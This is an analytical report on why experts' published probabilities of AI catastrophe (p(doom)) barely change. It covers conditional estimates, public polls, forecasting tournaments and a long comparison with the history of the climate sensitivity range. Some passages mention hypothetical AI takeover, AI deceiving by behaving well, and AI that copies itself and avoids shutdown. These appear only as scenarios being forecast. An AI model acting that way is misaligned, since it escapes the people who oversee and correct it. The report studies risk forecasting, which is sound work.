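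He also wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. That range covers 2.4 log-odds units, while halving a factor moves the total by only 0.7. A reader comparing two of his totals therefore couldn't tell whether the difference came from a halved factor or from this variation.

Pessimists have much less room to offset a lower probability for one step by raising the others. According to AI Impacts, Soares reached his 77% with the same six-step model. For six probabilities to multiply to 77%, each must be at least 77%, so none can grow by more than about a third. If he halved any one of them, the total could not exceed 50%, even if he raised all the others to 100%.

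### Scenario lists and published conditionals

Wildeford's estimate has a different structure. He listed futures that exclude one another, so their probabilities add instead of multiplying. Five of the thirteen count as existential catastrophes from AI:

| Future, by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| One unaligned AI takes sole control of the world | 13% |
| AI is broadly aligned with human values, but people cause a catastrophe by abusing animals or digital minds | 7% |
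| A group of people deliberately takes over the world using AI | 4% |
| An unaligned AI causes human extinction | 1% |
| A group takes over using AI and causes extinction in the process | 0.2% |
| Total | 25.2% |

If he came to think that sole control by one AI was half as likely, he would have to reassign 6.5 points. Moving them to futures in which people survive would lower the total to 18.7%, while moving them to another catastrophe would leave it at 25.2%. None of the other four rows describes many AI systems gradually displacing people, so he would probably need to add a row for that. He would also have to explain why all 6.5 points belonged there rather than with the safe futures. His later figure of 22% came from a private conversation and a Slack channel, and nobody has published the rows behind it.

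Christiano's 2023 figures are more informative about human effort than about scenarios. They imply that realistic effort cuts the chance of takeover by human-built systems from 50% to 15%. If he came to think effort would help only half as much, the 15% should rise to about 33%.

When a reader asked how much his estimate depended on progress in alignment research, he answered that it depended on questions nobody could yet answer and had little to do with any research then under way. The questions included whether AI systems would learn to behave well in order to deceive, whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones, and how much intellectual work AI would do before it was able to take over. He added that someone confident the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures. Readers therefore know roughly which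 discoveries should change his estimate. But he didn't give separate figures for fast and gradual takeoffs, so they can't work out how much his total should have moved when he later changed his scenario.

Another participant in that discussion put the chance of catastrophe above 95% if governments and companies failed to respond adequately. They said their overall estimate had changed almost entirely because of changes in how likely they thought an adequate response was. The world's handling of COVID-19 had made them much more pessimistic about that, and the public reaction to the 2023 open letter had made them slightly less so. Their overall estimate should therefore change a great deal after an effective new treaty, but hardly at all if one takeover scenario replaced another. An outsider can be confident of this only because the person published the 95% figure.

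Few people publish conditional estimates. AI Impacts lists 25 estimates, and the conditional ones depend on how much safety work or regulation there is, or on whether someone builds superhuman AI. None is conditional on takeoff speed. One of the most useful is a pair from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. In 2023 he gave an 80% chance that humanity would not survive the next 50 years, and more than 90% without a major international effort to regulate AI. If the second figure is exactly 90% and such an effort would cut the risk to 50%, he must have thought the effort 25% likely. Once it was clear that no such effort was coming, his estimate should rise from 80% to more than 90%. Publishing the second number took him one sentence and committed him to that change in advance.

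### Whether arguments move the public

Experiments can also test whether reasons affect estimates. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 members of the American public in total, 500 of them in the largest poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and then gave their probability again.

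In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. The organizers attributed the drop to a list of counterarguments printed under each argument. When they removed the lists in later rounds, estimates rose overall. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The difference between rises and falls is weak evidence of a real effect, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7% of the time.

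One of the eleven "arguments" was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third for how compelling it was, but was among the worst at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. Results also depended on how people entered their answers. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Those who chose from a set of ranges started with lower estimates.

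The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, though advocates rely on it heavily in public. It gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. Participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so a reader suggested that the 5% had acted as an anchor and pulled estimates down towards it.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, including progress that is too fast and tools that are too dangerous. Arguments about AI systems as hostile new agents ranked lower. This suggests that different scenarios may affect people's estimates differently. But AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy, and a paragraph about music raised estimates nearly as much, so the results are weak evidence that the contents of any argument mattered.

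*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a better-informed audience. Soares and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case for extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

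Of those 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 chose the same range again. The median went from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. How much people moved depended on what they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
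| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern would appear if people respond to reasons, because hearing an argument for the first time should change an estimate more than hearing it again. It would also appear if people who have held an estimate for years no longer reconsider it. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, too few to support any conclusion about the direction of change. The answer ranges were up to 20 points wide, so small changes would not show.

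The design also can't show whether the talk persuaded people or they agreed out of politeness. There was no comparison group, people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. But the survey instructions were to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the rise probably doesn't reflect new pessimism about regulation.

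### Forecasters who argued for months

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest that Narayanan and Kapoor cited, gave people far more time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. The organizers gave prizes for good written explanations. Because nobody could score forecasts about 2100, they also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

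Hadshar reports that the AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of organized argument. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The tournament did not include conditional forecasts of extinction by AI, but a later survey did. Among those who answered, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070 raised the superforecasters' estimate from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%.

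Their beliefs about when AI would arrive therefore affected their estimates, at least in the numbers they gave. If one person held the superforecasters' median estimates, that person could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%, since a 22.5% chance of a 1% risk already comes to 0.225%. Anyone with those views who has since become nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2070 should now put the risk at about 1%. An estimate still at 0.225% would need an explanation, just as an AI safety researcher's unchanged 30% would.

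*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller follow-up that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023, looked directly at people's reasons. It brought together eleven people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers, and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated in an online forum and in one-on-one video calls, usually with a moderator, where each had to summarize the other's position. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well.

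The two groups' estimates barely converged. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, though mostly not because of the skeptics. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited growing government and public attention to AI, as Kokotajlo did that year. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason.

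Unusually, the fifth participant kept much of their concern and said they had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. This was possible because Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. Under that definition, a future in which people are comfortable but powerless doesn't count. A person who came to expect gradual disempowerment instead of sudden extinction should therefore have reported a lower probability of existential catastrophe, even if they considered the new future just as bad.

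### What the participants said would change their minds

The same project produced the largest published set of conditional estimates in this debate. For each of more than 30 possible events, almost all with a deadline of 2030, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. The table shows group medians for six of the events.

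| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance it happens | Worried group: catastrophe if it does / if not | Skeptics: catastrophe if it does / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
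| AI becomes more efficient very quickly | 15% | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |

The question about efficiency is the closest of these to takeoff speed. The worried group's two conditional estimates are nine points apart. By the formula for fast and gradual takeoffs, someone with these views who became 40 points less confident in rapid gains should lower their estimate by three to four points. Ordinary day-to-day variation would hide a change that small. These participants' own conditional estimates therefore imply an almost unchanged number, and they gave those estimates in 2023, before anyone could accuse them of explaining away a particular failure. The comparison is loose, because efficiency before 2030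 is only one part of how fast a takeoff might be.

The mathematics question now offers a test. In 2023 the typical worried participant thought that AI solving novel problems would leave the danger about the same or slightly lower. By November 2026 AI systems had produced hundreds of new results, and Christiano gave them as one reason for his shorter timelines. Nobody has published the participants' current estimates. If they have become more worried since 2023 and cite the mathematics, they are treating it as a reason for worry after saying in advance that it wouldn't raise the danger. They could fairly answer that they had imagined a few results, not hundreds.

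Both groups would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The five researchers in the first row were Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda. For the skeptics, the most informative event was a rise in the superforecasters' median to at least 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take such a change as a sign of important new evidence than simply conform. Either way, part of the worried group's estimate depends on other people's published numbers. If those five keep their figures out of habit, everyone waiting for them to move will keep their own estimates too.

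No single event would have done much to settle the dispute. The test of whether AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would have brought the groups closest, but the researchers expected it to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Much of the disagreement was about the more distant future. The worried group's median year for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups' estimates of the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were similar, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics.

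The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that views that arguments barely change may come from general worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to the truth. One reader thought these motives were uneven, because AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2%. Another reader pointed out that anyone predicting a break with all past experience has to rely on long theoretical arguments, whatever their motives.

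The institute also left open how much people's "stories" of AI going well or badly affect their forecasts. It proposed sorting participants by story and comparing their forecasts. The team's later article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), has a subtitle about the limits of this kind of collaboration.

### How far this applies to prominent researchers

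Polls of the public are the least relevant here, because someone who has thought about AI only briefly has no long-held estimate to defend and no failure scenario to give up. These polls mainly show how much a stated probability can depend on the answer format and on a number printed nearby.

The worried participants in the 2023 project are a much closer match, since most of them worked on AI safety. But the researchers who ran the project left the participants' names out of the published report, paid them for their time and looked for people who would communicate cooperatively. A well-known researcher has a public estimate, an audience that remembers it and perhaps a book that depends on it, all of which should make the estimate harder to change. But such a researcher also usually knows the arguments better and hears important news sooner, and so has more occasions to change it.

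All these studies gave people arguments and information, but the dispute over stable estimates is about what happens when people lose a reason they already had. An experiment could test this by asking researchers for a probability and a favored scenario, having them assume that scenario was impossible, and asking for the probability again. Asking once more a year later, after real news about takeoff speed, would show whether their estimates changed as they had said they would.

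### Observations that would separate the explanations

Suppose a researcher publishes how certain events would change their estimate, and when those events happen, the estimate changes as promised. Suppose also that this has a 60% chance of happening if the estimate rests on many routes to catastrophe, and a 20% chance if the researcher is protecting a conclusion. Seeing it would then triple the odds of the first explanation relative to the second.

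Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the ratings in the table are rough judgments about what each explanation predicts for one person over several years. Anchoring predicts equal but small responses to good and bad news, so it fits the second test almost as well as sound reasoning does. The third test suits people who think the routes are separate. Someone who thinks the routes share a cause needs no offset, but should have given similar conditional probabilities for each kind of takeoff from the start.

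| Observation | Many routes | Motivated reasoning | Anchoring | Noise | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person states conditionals in advance and later follows them | Likely | Unlikely, if the news is unwelcome | Unlikely; the moves are too small | Unlikely | **Partial.** The 2023 project, Christiano and Critch published conditionals, but no later estimates test them |
| The number responds about equally to good and bad news | Likely | Unlikely | Likely, but with small moves | Unlikely to continue for long | **Partial.** Kokotajlo lowered his estimate after good news; he has no published figure from after the bad news |
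| One factor rises as another falls, with a separate reason and date for each | Fairly likely | Unlikely; the second change tends to follow the first without new evidence | Unlikely | Unlikely | **Slight.** One anonymous participant explained moving probability to takeover, but that person's estimate of catastrophe fell |
| The person gave the new route its own probability before the old one weakened | Likely | Less likely | No strong prediction | No strong prediction | **Partial.** Sotala named a gradual route in 2016 without a probability; the 2020 survey has probabilities but no names |

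## A comparable case: the climate sensitivity range that barely moved for decades

AI researchers have published little of the evidence that would separate these explanations. Climate science has a better-documented case of an estimate that barely moved while the methods behind it changed. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average global temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. An American panel put it at 1.5–4.5°C in 1979. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, raised the lower bound to 2°C in 2007 but went back to 1.5–4.5°C in 2013. Scientists narrowed the range in 2020 and 2021, so we can now judge how good the old one was. The comparison with p(doom) is this report's, not theirs.

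### How the 1979 panel reached its range

Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days in July 1979 at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, made one estimate from basic physics. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating per square meter. If nothing else changed, the Earth would have to warm by about 1°C to radiate that much extra heat into space. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which also traps heat and raises the warming to about 2°C. Melting snow and ice add more, because the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight. Allowing for the uncertainty in these effects gave a range of 1.6–4.5°C, with 2.4°C as a likely value.

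The panel relied mainly on five computer simulations from two groups, one led by Syukuro Manabe at a government laboratory in Princeton and one led by James Hansen at NASA. Only one of the five had been published. The simulations' predictions ranged from about 2°C to 3.9°C. Charney and colleagues thought Manabe's models probably understated the warming and Hansen's probably overstated it, so they took a lower bound of 2°C from Manabe's results and an upper bound of 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's two. To allow for error, they then extended the range by 0.5°C at the bottom and 1°C at the top, where high clouds made them less sure. This gave the range of 1.5–4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C. They described the judgments behind the bounds as "at best informed guesses".

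Sherwood, Webb and colleagues pointed out in 2020, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, that the 1979 panel didn't say how likely the true value was to fall inside its range. By 2013 the IPCC was giving the same range a probability of at least 66%, which made the claim more definite.

### Explanations for the stability

One explanation is that the panel was right and later work kept confirming it. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment*, a paper written about thirty years later, calls the 1979 report prescient and finds many of its conclusions still valid. The original evidence gives this explanation some support, because the two groups had built their models independently and the calculation from basic physics gave almost the same range as the simulations. Later reviewers could also use the warming observed since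 the nineteenth century and evidence about ancient climates. According to Sherwood and colleagues, reviews in 2013 and 2017 found both lines of evidence broadly consistent with what scientists knew about the physical processes.

However, the assessments were less independent than the evidence. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982) updated the 1979 report, and its panel included both Manabe and Hansen. The panel's chairman ran the laboratory where Manabe worked, and members of Charney's panel reviewed the draft. The new panel discussed two studies that predicted much less warming and judged them flawed, though their authors remained unconvinced. Bert Bolin, who had served on the 1979 panel, later chaired the IPCC. A small field can hardly avoid such overlaps, and the dissenting studies may well have been flawed. But agreement between assessments is weaker evidence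 when many of the same people took part in them.

In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues offered a different explanation. They argued that the range had become an anchor that held science and policy together while the justification for it changed. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* describes the history they used as evidence. Modelers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each one and seeing how much it warmed. Assessment reports then used the spread of results to tell policymakers how much warming to expect. In 1995 Bolin presented the 1.5–4.5°C range to governments at the first UN climate conference in Berlin as one of science's main messages. Climate sensitivity had become a measurable property of the Earth, and policymakers' interest created demand for research to measure it.

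Lahn calls climate sensitivity a boundary object, something different groups can use without agreeing on exactly what it means. A modeler could read 1.5–4.5°C as a summary of how models behave, while a government official read it as a fact about the planet. Both uses depended only on the numbers, so neither was disrupted when the reasons for those numbers changed.

van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010), in *Beyond consensus*, suggest how this could happen without anyone intending it. They argue that panels set up to build consensus tend to anchor on earlier consensus positions and to give too little attention to disagreement. A committee that wants to change a range has to agree on a new one, whereas it can keep the old one even if its members would each have changed it differently.

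Studies disagreed about climate sensitivity. In *Climate change and the Precautionary Principle*, van der Sluijs and Turkenburg (2006) cite a 2004 study with a 5–95% range of 2.4–5.4°C and a 2005 study that found values as high as 11.5°C. Across eight attempts to quantify the uncertainty, the central estimate varied from 2°C to 6°C. They complain that IPCC projections from 1996 and 2001 did not reflect this uncertainty, but this is weak evidence of anchoring because the analyses they cite came out after those projections. The IPCC's decision to keep 4.5°C as its upper bound in 2013 is more relevant, but it could reflect either attachment to the old number or reasonable doubt about the highest estimates.

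The history also can't show that the range would have moved more without the anchor. It documents changes in how people used and understood the numbers, but measuring the effect of anchoring would require knowing what later panels would have concluded if they had never seen the 1979 range.

The range was also so wide that many changes in what scientists believed would not have moved it. For its 2001 projections, the IPCC used seven models with sensitivities from 1.7°C to 4.2°C, all inside the range. If new models had moved the average from 2.5°C to 3.5°C, the same range could still have covered most of them.

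Some discoveries also had opposite effects on the uncertainty. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, reports that since 2013, better knowledge of clouds had roughly halved the uncertainty about their effect on warming. But researchers had also learned that the geographical pattern of warming changes over the decades, which can make the planet more sensitive later. As a result, the warming observed so far could no longer rule out high sensitivity by itself, though the IPCC had thought in 2013 that it could. Each change has a published reason, and similar evidence would help support a claim that changes in someone's p(doom) had offset each other.

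### How researchers narrowed the range

Sherwood and 24 co-authors combined three lines of evidence: physical processes such as cloud formation, the historical record of warming, and ancient climates. For each line, they estimated how likely the evidence would be at each possible value of climate sensitivity. Write S for the sensitivity and E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the three lines. If the lines are independent once S is given, then

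P(S|E₁, E₂, E₃) is proportional to P(S) × P(E₁|S) × P(E₂|S) × P(E₃|S)

where P(S) is the probability given to each value before looking at the evidence. Multiplying makes several modest pieces of evidence strong together. Suppose each line is four times as likely if the sensitivity is 3°C as it is if the sensitivity is 1.5°C. One line alone leaves the lower value fairly plausible, but the three together favor 3°C by a factor of 64.

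The calculation depends heavily on whether the lines of evidence are independent. If three methods each have a typical error of 1°C and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 0.58°C. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.82°C. Sherwood and colleagues judged their three lines largely independent, but they had used climate models to help interpret all of them and warned that a mistake in the models could affect every line. They therefore repeated the calculation with different assumptions and considered the effect of leaving out a whole line of evidence.

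They also described what would have to be true for the sensitivity to be very low or very high, so that readers could judge how plausible that was. A sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence. The amount of cooling at the height of the last ice age was strong evidence against a value above 4.5°C. Their main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C, which stayed within 2.3–4.5°C when they varied the assumptions.

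Part of the improvement came from agreeing on what to estimate. Some earlier results had seemed to conflict only because their definitions were vague or inconsistent. Sherwood and colleagues estimated the long-term warming implied by the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Charney's panel had meant the final warming with ice sheets and vegetation held fixed, so the two quantities still differ slightly.

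In 2021 the IPCC also adopted a narrower range. Forster and colleagues gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5–4°C, and considered it virtually certain that the value was above 1.5°C. They didn't use the newest models' sensitivities directly as evidence, although the 1979 range had been based mainly on model results. The newest models had a higher average sensitivity and a wider spread than the IPCC's assessment, and some of the most sensitive ones fitted recent warming and ancient climates poorly. The best estimate was still 3°C after this large change of method, which suggests that different kinds of evidence were leading to the same answer.

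| Assessment | Range | Probability that the true value is inside | How the authors reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | Not stated | Five simulations by two groups, with margins added by judgment |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | At least 66% | Several lines of evidence, without a formal combined calculation |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9°C | 66% | Three lines of evidence with explicit likelihoods |
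| Forster and colleagues, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | At least 66% | Several lines of evidence, with model sensitivities not used directly |

Nic Lewis disputes the new range, having combined the evidence differently and arrived at much lower values. *Climate Sensitivity*, a post on the blog And Then There's Physics, discusses his response but describes the 2020 result as reasonable. Explicit likelihoods let critics identify the assumption they reject and calculate how much it matters, though they don't settle such disputes.

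### How good the old range was

The old range turned out to be roughly consistent with better evidence, whatever had kept it stable. The 2021 range lies entirely inside it and has the same central value. Nobody has observed the full warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the old range has not been checked against the actual outcome.

If anything, the 2013 range of 1.5–4.5°C was too wide for its stated probability, which allowed up to a one-in-three chance that the true value was outside it. The main calculation by Sherwood and colleagues gives about a 17% chance of a value above 3.9°C and a 5% chance of one below 2.3°C, which implies a less than 22% chance of a value outside 1.5–4.5°C. Between 2013 and 2021, the IPCC narrowed the range mostly from the bottom, raising the lower bound by 1°C and reducing the upper bound by 0.5°C.

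Even a correct range can be expensive if it is too wide. Wagner and Zeckhauser explain in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* that damage accelerates as temperature rises, so uncertainty about climate sensitivity raises the expected cost of warming. Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the uncertainty would save an average of $10 trillion if governments responded in the best possible way.

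None of this refutes the anchoring argument. If the first panel chose a good range, later panels would also have ended up with one by simply deferring to it. A number that people anchored on can therefore be right, and later evidence that it was right doesn't show that they had good reasons for keeping it.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

In both cases, a fairly small group of specialists produced most of the influential estimates and reviewed one another's work, while outsiders used the numbers without always knowing what they meant. The methods or scenarios behind the estimates also changed over the years. The climate range is a much clearer example of stability, though, because the IPCC changed the published figures only once before 2020, raising the lower bound by half a degree in 2007, and reversed that change six years later. No named AI researcher has clearly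 kept the same probability of the same event after changing their favored scenario.

The climate range also came from committees. Someone who changes their own p(doom) doesn't have to negotiate the new figure with anyone, so the pressure towards old consensus positions that van der Sluijs and colleagues describe doesn't apply directly. An individual can still anchor on an earlier figure or defer to colleagues, but those are different mechanisms.

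The most important difference is in the evidence. Scientists can measure temperatures, the heat entering the oceans and the radiation leaving the Earth, all of which depend on climate sensitivity. They can also study ice ages and warm periods, when the climate responded to large changes. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, and there are no past cases to study. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, that will be consistent with a true risk of either 5% or 50%.

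AI risk also has fewer independent lines of evidence. The experts who answer surveys have read the theoretical arguments and seen the experiments on current models, so the surveys aren't independent of either. Many of the theoretical arguments also share the premise that a misaligned AI could defeat humanity. Multiplying the likelihoods from all this evidence as if it were independent would produce far too much confidence, whether the result was close to 0% or 100%.

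Charney's panel could start from well-tested physics, which made its first estimate more likely to be roughly right and gave later researchers a way to check it. Early p(doom) estimates had no comparable foundation. If AI researchers anchored on a bad number, it could last as long as the climate range did, and they would have no equivalent of ice age data to correct it with.
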